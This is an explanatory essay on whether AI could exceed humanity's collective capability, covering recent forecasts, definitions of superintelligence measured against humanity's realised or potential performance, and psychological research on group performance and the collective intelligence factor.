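# Can AI exceed the collective capability of humanity?

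## What is being compared when AI is set against all of humanity?

Most comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) and people compare a machine with one person, such as a chess champion, a doctor or a leading scientist. A more demanding comparison is with humanity as a whole, meaning some eight billion people and the companies, universities and governments through which they work. An AI could outdo every individual alive and still fall short of what people do together, such as designing an airliner, which no single person can do. In early 2026 the heads of two large AI developers gave dates for versions of the claim that AI will exceed humanity as a whole.

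### Ability and quantity

In a session in Davos, Switzerland, on 22 January 2026, Elon Musk, whose companies develop the chatbot Grok, said he expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest. By 2030 or 2031, he said, "AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively" (World Economic Forum, 2026).

Four weeks later, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke at a summit in New Delhi. *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, reports that he predicted data centres could hold more than half of the world's "intellectual capacity" by the end of 2028. He prefaced this with "if we are right", and Outlook Business reports that he also conceded that such projections could be wrong.

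Musk was predicting how well AI would perform against all of humanity together, while Altman was predicting what share of the world's thinking would happen in machines. Either forecast could come true without the other. If a data centre ran ten billion copies of a competent bookkeeper, it would hold most of the world's intellectual capacity on a simple head count, but those copies might never find a proof that a few dozen mathematicians could find. If a single machine designed a drug that every laboratory on Earth had failed to design, it would have beaten humanity at that task while doing a tiny fraction of the world's thinking.

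Comparing quantities also requires a unit, and Altman's sentence doesn't specify one. The unit could be arithmetic operations, words produced or hours of human-equivalent work, and estimates of AI's total thinking capacity depend heavily on which one the estimator picks.

Musk's wording has shifted between ability and quantity. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quotes an April 2024 interview in which Musk guessed that the total "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans in five years. This was a forecast about quantity, since compute means computing power. Fortune (2024) reported the same interview as a forecast that AI would be smarter than every human on Earth within five years. Read literally, that means smarter than each individual person, which Musk had already predicted for the end of 2025. In July 2026, according to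 The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he thought that AI might surpass the sum of all human intelligence within five years. That sum differs from humanity's collective capability because it leaves out whatever people gain or lose by working together.

Musk made this forecast in April 2024, January 2026 and July 2026, and each time the date was about five years away. Marcus makes a similar complaint about Musk's predictions of superhuman AI in general, saying the date has quietly slid from 2025 to 2027. This is a good reason to distrust the timetable, but it has little bearing on whether AI can exceed humanity's collective capability at all.

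Claims comparing AI with individuals, rather than with all of humanity, have become much bolder since the start of 2026. In Abu Dhabi on 2 November, Altman said that AI had begun the year mostly less smart than the smartest scientist, "and now it's mostly smarter than them", according to The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026). Landymore (2026) mocked the remark in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter*, but conceded that OpenAI's earlier boast of "PhD-level" intelligence appeared to have come true this year, "sort of".

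Even in its strongest form, Altman's November claim compares AI with individual scientists. It is still a large claim, because an AI that beat the leading specialist in every field would combine knowledge that no one person holds. But scientists in a field split problems up, check one another's results and build instruments for one another, so an AI could outperform each of them individually without outperforming them together.

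### From any one person to everyone

The older literature began by comparing machines with individual people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good, defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

Good chose this standard to support an argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a later history of the field, describes his idea as a self-improving machine that could eventually surpass humanity.

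So Good started with any one man and used self-improvement to reach a conclusion about mankind. His definition makes it easy to miss a gap in this argument. Whole industries design today's computers, and a machine that outdoes the cleverest chip designer does not automatically outdo the chip industry. Good's argument seems to need either a machine far enough ahead to do an industry's work alone, or many copies of it that can divide the work well.

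Superintelligence generally means an AI far above human level across nearly all tasks, though authors differ on whether "human level" refers to the best individual or to a collective. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought groups into the definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter that distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, describes all three.

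A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only somewhat sooner than one person would.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Bostrom's definition, as given in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires the whole system to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. This form does best on work that divides into parts, such as checking every published clinical trial for arithmetic errors, where a million readers could take a few trials each. It can be improved either by adding more intellects or by organising the existing ones better.

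A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster than people at the work they can do. Bostrom draws an analogy with other animals, such as a troop of chimpanzees, which would not discover calculus no matter how large it was or how much time it had. People might be similarly unable to do some tasks that a quality superintelligence could do.

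Humanity is already a collective intelligence on a very large scale, with the strengths and weaknesses of that form. The reading-group guide points out that companies, governments and academic fields are slow compared with their own members. When someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but no faster than any other individual would. The company did any thinking it contributed months earlier, when it drew up its procedures. AI would therefore probably overtake humanity at different times on different tasks, perhaps early where one mind must work through a long chain of steps in order, and later where billions of people can each take a piece.

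Bostrom added that each form could eventually create the others, so all three might end up able to do the same things indirectly. They still differ in what they can do directly, and forecasts with dates are mostly about these direct capabilities.

It is also unclear how much extra minds add to a group's ability. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so the total rate of advances stayed roughly flat. The reader blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot keep up with most of what other scientists produce and that funders cannot direct money efficiently. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy experiments had already been done, including one he did himself, and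 that each one after it was much harder.

The figures deserve little weight because they come from comments on a web page and depend on someone's choice of which advances were "significant". The disagreement is more useful because it bears on how much more today's scientists could achieve. They are perhaps doing about as well as anyone could in their place if problems have simply become harder, but could be achieving far more if poor organisation is to blame.

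### What a group does and what it could do

Comparing AI with all of humanity requires a common scale. Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, starts from the AI researcher Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-authored, draws on a formal version of the same idea. This version averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on the simpler ones.

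This approach is appealing because it ignores what is inside the system, so one can give a person, a committee, a company and a data centre the same tasks and score the results. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) on this scale as a system that performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

However, an AI might score above humanity on average while failing at things that any competent laboratory does every week. To guard against this, Genewein and colleagues reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems that outperform humanity on virtually all tasks.

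A further difficulty with groups is that "how well it performs" can mean how well the group actually does or how well it could do using everything its members know. Suppose a committee of three is choosing between two candidates for a job. All three members know of four points in favour of Anna and two in favour of Ben. Each has also learned a different additional point in Ben's favour from a phone call the others did not hear. So each member counts four points for Anna and three for Ben. They talk about what they all know, find that they agree, and appoint Anna unanimously. But between them they knew of five points in Ben's favour, so if the points matter equally, they chose the weaker candidate despite having all the facts they needed.

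The committee would have appointed Ben if a rule had made each member read out all of their notes before anyone voted. The members were not stupid or dishonest, and they did not need more time. Such a rule is part of a group's organisation, meaning the way it divides work, shares information and combines answers.

A group's realised performance is what it actually achieves on a task, under its existing institutions and with its conflicts and errors. For the committee, this was appointing Anna. A group's potential performance is the best that the same people could achieve, with the same time and tools, under the best possible organisation. For the committee, this was appointing Ben. AI can be compared with either humanity's realised performance or its potential performance. A formal definition has to settle awkward details, such as which people and tools to count, but the committee example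 is enough to show why the choice of benchmark matters.

Suppose the committee makes ten appointments a year and picks the better candidate in six of them. With the rule about notes, it would pick the better candidate in nine. Now a company offers the committee an AI system that picks the better candidate in eight. The AI is better than the committee as it now works but worse than the committee would be with the rule, even though the AI and the people are the same in both comparisons.

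The reversal can only happen when the AI's score lies between the two benchmarks. A group's potential performance is never lower than its realised performance, so an AI that beats the potential also beats the realised performance, and an AI that loses to the realised performance also loses to the potential. The choice of benchmark would hardly matter if humanity were already close to its potential, but if humanity falls far short, AIs across a wide range of capability would outperform the world's actual institutions without doing anything people could not have done themselves.

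The two benchmarks also suit different questions. Someone deciding whether to hand appointments over to the AI mostly wants to know how it compares with the committee as it stands, while someone asking whether the AI can do things people can't needs the higher benchmark. The committee could retake the lead next year by adopting the rule about notes, even if the AI doesn't change.

Published claims often leave the benchmark unspecified. Genewein and colleagues define theirs as humanity's potential, meaning the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve. Musk's "all of humanity collectively" could mean either that potential or what humanity achieves as it is now organised. If AI in 2031 outperformed the world's existing laboratories, firms and governments, but not what the same people could do if better organised, his forecast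 would be correct only by the second benchmark.

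## How can humanity's combined capability be defined?

Musk's forecast that AI will be smarter than "all of humanity collectively" can't be judged true or false without a definition of humanity's combined capability. There are at least four reasonable definitions, and an AI could exceed humanity under some but not others.

### Four candidates

The simplest definition is the performance of the best individual on each task, such as the strongest chess player at chess and the best surgeon at surgery. No living person could meet this standard on every task, but it leaves out what people can achieve by working together. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older expert survey that used a similar standard, asking about machines that greatly surpass "the performance of every human in most professions".

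Humanity's combined capability could also be defined as the total time people spend thinking, weighted by their ability. This measures quantity, as Altman's forecast about the world's "intellectual capacity" did. The other two possible definitions are humanity's realised performance and its potential performance, which differ only in how the same people are organised.

Some notation makes the differences easier to see. Let $S(x; P, O, t, E)$ be the score a group gets on task $x$, where $P$ is its people, $O$ their organisation, $t$ the time they have and $E$ their tools, from textbooks to telescopes. The best individual's score, the realised performance and the potential performance are then:

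$$B(x) = \max_{i \in P} S(x; \{i\}, t, E)$$

$$R(x) = S(x; P, O_{\text{actual}}, t, E)$$

$$M(x) = \max_{O \text{ feasible}} S(x; P, O, t, E)$$

Weighted thinking time is $H = \sum_i a_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the number of hours person $i$ spends thinking and $a_i$ is a weight for that person's ability. The formula doesn't include the task or how people are organised.

*Superminds Test* (2026), a study of societies of AI agents, uses almost the same set-up. The group's output depends on what each member would produce alone and on an "interaction structure", which corresponds to $O$. The study counts a group as collectively intelligent when it beats its best member working alone ($R(x) > B(x)$ in the notation above). It also points out that agents who never read one another's outputs are equivalent to a collection of separate agents, however capable each one is. A million such agents could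 have a very large $H$ and still do no better than the best of them.

Suppose five engineers have a day to work out why a dam is leaking, and a panel marks their diagnosis out of 100. Ruth, the best of them, would score 70 working alone. The five together score 60, because Ruth defers to a senior colleague who is wrong about the drainage. They would have scored 90 if each had first written down what they had seen and Ruth had then combined the notes. An AI with the same drawings and readings scores 75.

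The AI scores 5 points more than Ruth and 15 more than the team as it actually works, but 15 fewer than the team could have scored. Someone selling the AI could therefore truthfully say that it outperforms both the best engineer and the whole team, even though the same five people are capable of better. Counting hours doesn't help decide which of the team's scores to compare the AI with, since the engineers put in the same five working days whether they score 60 or 90.

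In this example the team does worse than its best member. A team designing an airliner would do better than its best member, because one person alone would hardly score at all. So an AI could beat every individual without beating the realised group, or beat the group without beating every individual.

Potential performance, by contrast, can never be below that of the best individual. Any group can let its best member do the task alone and submit that answer, which scores $B(x)$. Since $M(x)$ is the highest score under any feasible organisation, including this one, it must be at least $B(x)$.

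This argument needs "best" to mean best on average, not best in hindsight. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right, but the group had no way to know beforehand whom to follow. The argument also assumes that the group can find out who its best member is. That is easy in chess, where players have ratings, and much harder for a new kind of problem.

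### Published definitions

The most explicit published definitions of superintelligence mostly use humanity's potential performance as the benchmark, but they differ considerably in how they describe the people involved. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) defines superintelligence as doing better than all of humanity could "if we coordinated globally". This definition specifies who is included and loosely indicates how they are organised, but it gives no time limit.

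*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) defines a "t-AGI" as a system that outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts get time $t$ for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams or diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at things like founding a company. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would have to beat them at basically everything. He extends the definition to groups with a "(t, n)-AGI", which beats any group of $n$ people working together on a task for time $t$. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

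The phrase "any group of $n$ people" sets a high standard for small groups because it includes the best-chosen team of that size. But there is only one group of eight billion, so at that size the standard depends on how people work together, which the 2023 definition doesn't specify. If they work as they do now, the standard is their realised performance over a year. If they coordinate as in Ngo's 2020 wording, it is close to their potential performance.

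The Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues makes this clearer by using humanity's potential as its benchmark. People may reach that potential either through their best individual or through a group of the ideal size, so the benchmark can't be lower than what the best individual can do. The report gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology, education, textbooks and other cultural products available in 2010. A superintelligence should reliably outperform such groups and also be faster, for example by a factor of ten or more.

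The 2010 date is meant to close a loophole. People become more capable as their tools improve, and in principle they could beat any AI by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues judge that their hypothetical experts, with ten years and 2010 technology, could not do this. They also considered, but did not adopt, a "human obsolescence" definition, under which people would add nothing to what the AI could do alone.

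A rather different approach comes from Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. The name refers to a scale that ranks civilisations by how much energy they can extract. Chojecki's scale ranks AI systems by what they can do without help, and its top level, superintelligence, requires an AI to beat teams of human experts on a fixed set of tests. The tests fall into families, such as coding or web tasks, and the AI and the experts face the same tests, infrastructure and price caps. For each family $F$ the scale computes a margin:

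$$m(F) = \frac{q_{\text{AI}}(F) - q_{\text{experts}}(F)}{\sigma(F)}$$

Here $q$ is the average quality of the work, and $\sigma(F)$ is the standard error of the difference, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Chojecki suggests requiring a margin of 2, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence that the difference is real. The AI must reach this margin in every family. The top level has further conditions, including ones on cost and on how fast the system improves itself.

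This margin measures how sure one can be that the AI leads, but it is a poor measure of the lead's size. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the difference in quality between AI and experts varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks in a family, the AI needs an average lead of 0.04 to reach a margin of 2. With 2,500 tasks, it needs only 0.004. An AI could therefore pass this part of the test with a lead too small to notice in practice, whereas superintelligence usually means ability far above human level.

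Chojecki's test also uses real teams of experts as they actually work, so it measures the realised performance of a few teams at most. His definition even allows the best existing automated systems to replace the experts, so the test may not involve any people.

### Which tasks count?

Each of these definitions needs a set of tasks, and whether an AI outperforms people at "most tasks" or "virtually all tasks" depends on how the tasks are counted. If 900 of the 1,000 tasks on a list are kinds of programming, an AI that outperforms people only at programming would meet the "most tasks" standard. The same AI would outperform people at only one task if the list counted programming as a single entry.

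The best-known attempt to avoid this arbitrariness is Legg and Hutter's (2007) measure in *Universal Intelligence*. They describe every task as an exchange in which an agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and rewards. The agent can be anything that turns what it has seen so far into a next action. Legg and Hutter give the example of a human pushing buttons on a keyboard, and an organised group would also qualify.

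An agent's score in one environment is the total reward it can expect to collect, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. They then add up its scores over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

In this formula $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected reward in it. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because they want the measure to reward agents for applying Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

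The measure sensibly gives narrow systems low scores. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. It would score almost perfectly at chess, but chess is only one of infinitely many environments and not an especially simple one. Deep Blue would therefore score lower overall than a crude program that records which actions have worked so far and usually repeats them.

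This measure is attractive for comparing AI with humanity because nobody gets to pick the tasks, but its weights may favour the wrong ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those that take 100 bits or fewer. The things that eight billion people can do and one person can't, such as running a vaccination campaign, presumably take far more than 100 bits to describe. An environment that needs 1,000 bits would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Humanity might therefore score hardly any better on this measure than one clever and patient person.

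Others have objected to the weighting more generally. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The most damaging result comes from Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Hutter had co-written the original definition. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs the program. Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is some reference machine on which it gets very nearly the top score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

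Their proof relies on rather contrived machines, and they hope researchers might one day identify a natural one. Until then, the measure depends on an arbitrary choice of machine instead of an arbitrary list of tasks. That may still be an improvement, since it is harder to rig a test by choosing a programming language than by choosing the questions, but it can't give humanity a score that everyone has to accept.

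Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, say they don't use the score literally. They take from it the idea of a continuous scale, and mention that one could restrict the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". This seems right to me because those are the tasks people care about in the comparison, though it again raises the question of who chooses them.

A list of human interests still needs a rule for combining results, because AI systems tend to be very strong at some things and weak at others. Chojecki combines scores on ten broad abilities, such as planning and memory, using a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. A system that scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, and a zero on any ability makes the whole index zero.

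### Time, tools and people

Chojecki's price caps are unusual because the other definitions limit what people may use but place few or no limits on the AI. Legg and Hutter put no limits on an agent's internal workings. Ngo deliberately leaves out how much computing power the AI gets. He expects that the hard part will be getting an AI to do a task at all, and that a negligible share of the world's computers will usually be enough once it can.

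Whether this is fair depends on what is being asked. The resources used hardly matter if the question is whether AI can do something that people can't, but they matter a lot to someone choosing between AI and people. If the AI that scored 75 on the dam had used a month's output from a power station, most owners would probably still hire the engineers.

It is also hard to decide whether a time limit should include earlier learning. One reader of Ngo's essay pointed out that the physicist Ed Witten could answer some questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions built up over many years. Ngo replied that questions tailored to what an expert has been studying don't make a fair comparison, and that the study belongs under a longer time limit. Another reader objected that a year is too short for "basically everything", since people take longer than that to become surgeons or learn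 higher mathematics from scratch.

The definitions are hard to rank because their time limits differ. Ngo's eight billion people, working for a year, supply eight billion person-years. Genewein and colleagues' experts supply between 100,000 and 900,000, or about 9,000 to 80,000 times fewer. But they are all experts, and they have ten years to run one experiment after another. Ngo's standard is probably higher for work that divides into many small pieces, while Genewein and colleagues' standard may be higher for work where each step has to wait for the last.

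Both definitions also measure capability on each task as if the whole group worked only on that task. If all eight billion people spent a year on fusion power, no one would be left to grow food. Humanity could not reach its potential on every task at once, so an AI might fall short of $M(x)$ on each task and still get more done than humanity across all of them.

### How much idealisation?

Humanity's potential performance depends heavily on which organisations count as feasible. An organisation is a set of rules, and one possible set specifies exactly which keys a room of typists should press. If any rules were allowed, the right ones would have the typists produce a correct proof of any theorem that has a proof short enough to type. Humanity's potential would then be perfect on every task with a written answer, so no AI could exceed it on those tasks.

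To rule this out, people must be able to adopt the rules without already knowing the answer. A simple way to ensure this is to fix the organisation before anyone sees the particular problem. That would allow rules like "write down your observations before you discuss them" and "follow whoever has the best record on this kind of problem", but not "blame the drainage".

A definition also has to account for the time communication takes. If each of eight billion people spoke for ten seconds, one listener would need about 2,500 years to hear them all, so any feasible organisation of humanity would have to summarise most information or leave it unshared. With 30,000 experts, the same exercise would take about 83 hours. This is one reason to find Genewein and colleagues' definition easier to reason about than Ngo's, even though it covers a much smaller group. Theorems about ideal groups can narrow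 down what perfect organisation would achieve, but they don't determine how close to perfect a definition should assume humanity's organisation to be.

Motivation is harder to define. Taken literally, global coordination would mean no wars or trade secrets. A stricter reading keeps people as selfish and quarrelsome as they are and changes only the rules, for instance by paying them to share what they know. This reading fits the idea of "the same people" better, and it implies a lower combined capability for AI to exceed.

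### Is there one quantity to compare?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a single human level that AI could exceed. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence is "high-dimensional and relational, not a single quantity", so it need not be clearly above or below a human level. They also say it is unclear what "human scale" means, because human intelligence is already collective. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. The system, they write, was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

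The point about human scale is sound, and it counts most against the best-individual bar. Ruth's score of 70 depends on textbooks, instruments and teachers that other people supplied, and without them she might score close to zero. But this is more a reason to state the people, organisation and tools on the human side, as $S(x; P, O, t, E)$ does, than a reason not to compare at all. Evans and colleagues themselves make such a comparison when they rank the accounting system above the scribe.

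One can compare an AI with humanity task by task, without reducing capability to a single quantity. If the AI does better on virtually all tasks, it is more capable overall under almost any sensible weighting of them. If it does better on only some, the answer should be a list of those tasks.

This reply has a limit, which follows from another of Leike and Hutter's theorems. Over all computable tasks, no agent can do at least as well as another on every task and better on at least one. Wherever an AI and humanity would act differently, someone can construct a task that gives full reward forever to whoever acts as humanity would at that point, and none to anyone else. The AI will lose at that task, however capable it is. Nobody is interested in tasks like this, but they show that "better at everything" only makes sense for a restricted list of tasks.

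Comparing task by task doesn't fully remove the difficulty that capability can be relational. How well a negotiator does depends on the other party, so scoring such tasks requires specifying the other party too.

### Could anyone measure it?

The Legg–Hutter score cannot be computed exactly, because no program can compute $K(\mu)$ in general. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition rather than a practical test, and say it is hard to know how well a human would do in complex environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the original unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and proposes a version that is easier to compute.

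Of the four candidates, the best individual is the easiest to measure, at least where there are contests or records. Realised performance is also observable, although someone has to decide which institutions' work to count. Weighted thinking time is harder to calculate because the weights would have to change from task to task. Two average clerks may get through as much filing as one excellent clerk, but perhaps no number of average mathematicians could replace the one who finds a proof.

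Nobody can observe potential performance directly, because nobody can try every way of organising people. If the engineers score 80 under a new rule, their potential is at least 80, so an AI that scores 75 has not exceeded it. An AI that scores 85 might have, but the engineers might also score higher than 85 under a rule nobody has tried. It is therefore much easier to show that an AI falls short of humanity's potential than that it has exceeded it.

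The version with 2010 technology is also hard to test. Today's experts can't forget what they have learned since 2010, and an AI trained on recent text may simply reproduce the answer to any problem solved since then. Unsolved problems make better tests, but few have ever had tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on them for ten years, so the fact that nobody has solved one is weak evidence that such a group couldn't.

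## What makes a group more capable than its members?

Five engineers studying a leaking dam may do better or worse together than the best of them would do alone. The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave the standard account of why in 1972:

$$\text{actual productivity} = \text{potential productivity} - \text{process loss}$$

Process loss is whatever a group wastes through poor motivation or coordination. Steiner thought that anyone who knew a group's resources and the demands of its task could estimate the group's potential. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* calls his view pessimistic, because he thought groups could hardly ever reach their potential.

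### Sums, best answers and weakest links

A group's potential depends on the task. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes the three types of task from Steiner's scheme that researchers have studied most.

In an additive task, the members' efforts add up. Suppose three people working alone think of 12, 9 and 7 ways to reduce litter, with no overlaps. Their potential as a group is 28 ideas. If they produce only 20 together, the shortfall of 8 is their process loss. Doubling the number of equally good members doubles the potential.

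In a disjunctive task, the group has to settle on one answer, so it can do at most as well as its best member. If each person has an independent 50% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 75% with two people and 87.5% with three. With 20 people it is above 99.999%, so adding another person makes almost no difference.

In a conjunctive task, the group succeeds only if every member does. If each climber on a rope has a 95% chance of getting past an overhang, a party of four has about an 81% chance and a party of 20 only about 36%. Extra members lower the group's potential, although good organisation can reduce the effect. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck point out that the stronger climbers can go ahead, fix ropes and help the others up.

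A made-up example shows why beating an individual is a low bar for a group. People pull 100 kg on average when alone, so four people could potentially pull 400 kg together, but groups of four pull only 105 kg. The groups do better than a typical member but lose almost three quarters of their potential.

Psychologists calculate this kind of potential by testing people alone and combining their results. Real groups sometimes exceed it, for instance when one member's remark gives another an idea that neither would have had alone. Richard Hackman and Charles Morris therefore added a term for process gains to the equation in 1975. Humanity's potential performance, as defined earlier, already includes such gains, so it can be higher than the potential calculated by Steiner's method.

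What eight billion people can do that a thousand can't depends heavily on which of the three kinds of task they face. In a disjunctive task, the group succeeds if any one member does. Suppose each person has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem. A team of 1,000 then has about a one-in-a-million chance of solving it, while a population of eight billion has a 99.97% chance.

This calculation generously assumes that people's attempts are independent and that somebody will notice the right answer among billions of wrong ones. But people who learned from the same textbooks tend to get stuck in the same places. The right answer is easy to notice when a problem has what Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck call a "eureka effect", meaning that people recognise the correct solution as soon as they see it. Mathematical proofs come close to this, since checking one is usually easier than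 finding it, but good economic policies don't. And if each individual's chance of solving a problem is zero, as with chimpanzees and calculus, adding more individuals won't help.

Most large projects mix all three kinds of task. When engineers develop an airliner, the hours they spend drawing its parts add up, only the best diagnosis of a fault matters, and every critical system must work for the aircraft to fly safely. A company that doubles its staff may therefore finish the drawings sooner but also make it more likely that one person's mistake grounds the plane.

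### Is there a general group ability?

Steiner's scheme treats each task separately. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor "general intelligence". If groups had a similar general ability, we could describe how capable a group is without listing tasks.

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested this on 699 people. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. The second study gave a broader set of tasks to 152 groups of two to five people.

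They then applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between many scores. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the first study and 44% in the second. The next largest accounted for only 18% and 20%. In tests of individuals, general intelligence typically accounts for 30–50%.

Each group also did another task that was not used to calculate the factor. In the first study, this was a game of checkers against a computer. A group's score on the factor had a correlation of 0.52 with how well it played, so the two measures shared about 27% of their variation (the square of the correlation). The members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.18 with how well the group played, too weak to distinguish from chance in 40 groups.

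The second study used an architectural design task. Among 63 people who worked alone, the more intelligent ones did better, with a correlation of 0.33 between intelligence and performance. When groups did the task, their members' average intelligence did not reliably predict performance, but the group factor did.

The finding that attracted most attention was about who was in the better groups. Across both studies, the group factor correlated at 0.26 with members' average social sensitivity, compared with 0.15 for their average intelligence and 0.19 for the intelligence of the most intelligent member. Woolley and colleagues measured social sensitivity by asking people to judge what someone was feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower, and groups with more women scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test.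 Motivation, cohesion and satisfaction did not predict the factor.

The difference between the correlations for social sensitivity (0.26) and intelligence (0.15) could easily be due to chance, because with at most 192 groups, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. Social sensitivity accounts for only about 7% of the variation between groups.

Two critiques appeared in 2017. In one, *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson reanalysed six earlier samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had barely tried. A group that makes no effort does badly at everything, and a few such groups are enough to make scores on unrelated tasks correlate. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support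 this explanation and that their critics had misread the evidence on the tasks.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accepted that a common factor exists but argued that it is the intelligence of the members. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. In their statistical model, it accounted for all of the common factor. They found no benefit from having more women or from taking turns more equally. These studies were small too, with 106 groups in total.

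The pattern of replications is a stronger reason for doubt. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) collected 19 samples in *g versus c*, seven of them from independent researchers. Every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors reproduced the collective intelligence factor, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. Rowe and colleagues also estimated that about 80% of the studies were too small to reliably detect the relationships being tested.

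In the pooled results, the group factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, compared with 0.06 for the members' average IQ. But nearly all the samples behind the 0.26 came from Woolley and her collaborators, and in older reviews covering a wider range of teams, the correlation for average IQ was 0.28. The evidence therefore gives an employer little basis for choosing between a team with a high average IQ and a team with a high group score.

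Christoph Riedl, Woolley and three colleagues published the largest analysis in favour of the factor in the same year. They again found a general factor, this time in more than 5,000 people in 1,356 groups, about seven times as many groups as in the 2010 paper. According to *Collective intelligence can be predicted and quantified, new study finds* (2021), a university announcement, the way groups collaborated was about twice as important as individual members' skill in predicting the factor. The analysis doesn't resolve the worry about independence, since Woolley and a 2010 co-author took part.

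In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 1,356 groups and found that dividing the general ability into three narrower factors, which they interpret as collective memory, attention and reasoning, fitted the data best. *High-performing teams*, a small study of students, found no significant link between group scores and turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the share of women, but groups with more conscientious members did somewhat better.

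Able members and good collaboration probably both help, and which matters more may depend on how much the people and their working methods differ in a given sample. If every group consists of students from one university, intelligence varies little between groups, so it can explain little of the difference in their performance.

### From teams to billions

Even if the factor is real, it is little help in comparing humanity with AI. A group's score shows how it ranks against other groups, and a group could rank first while doing worse than its best member would alone. Researchers also need many groups' scores on the same tasks to calculate the correlations behind the factor, and there is only one humanity.

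Results from small groups also may not apply to humanity as a whole. The groups that Rowe and colleagues reviewed had two to six members, who mostly worked together for an hour or two. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of the field, leaves out crowds because they belong to a higher level of analysis. A group of five contains 10 pairs of people, and everybody can hear everybody else. Eight billion people form about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs, nearly all of whom will never exchange a word. People on that scale work together through prices, laws, journals and managers, none of which Woolley's tasks involved. Equal turn-taking may help four people in a room, but we can't infer from that how to run a scientific field.

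In an experiment without conversation, described by Rowe and colleagues, Michal Kosinski and colleagues gave people an IQ test of visual puzzles with eight possible answers each. They then assembled imaginary groups at random and took each group's most common answer to each puzzle. The average person scored an IQ of 122, and groups of 12 scored the equivalent of 145. Scores kept rising up to 20 members, the largest size they tried.

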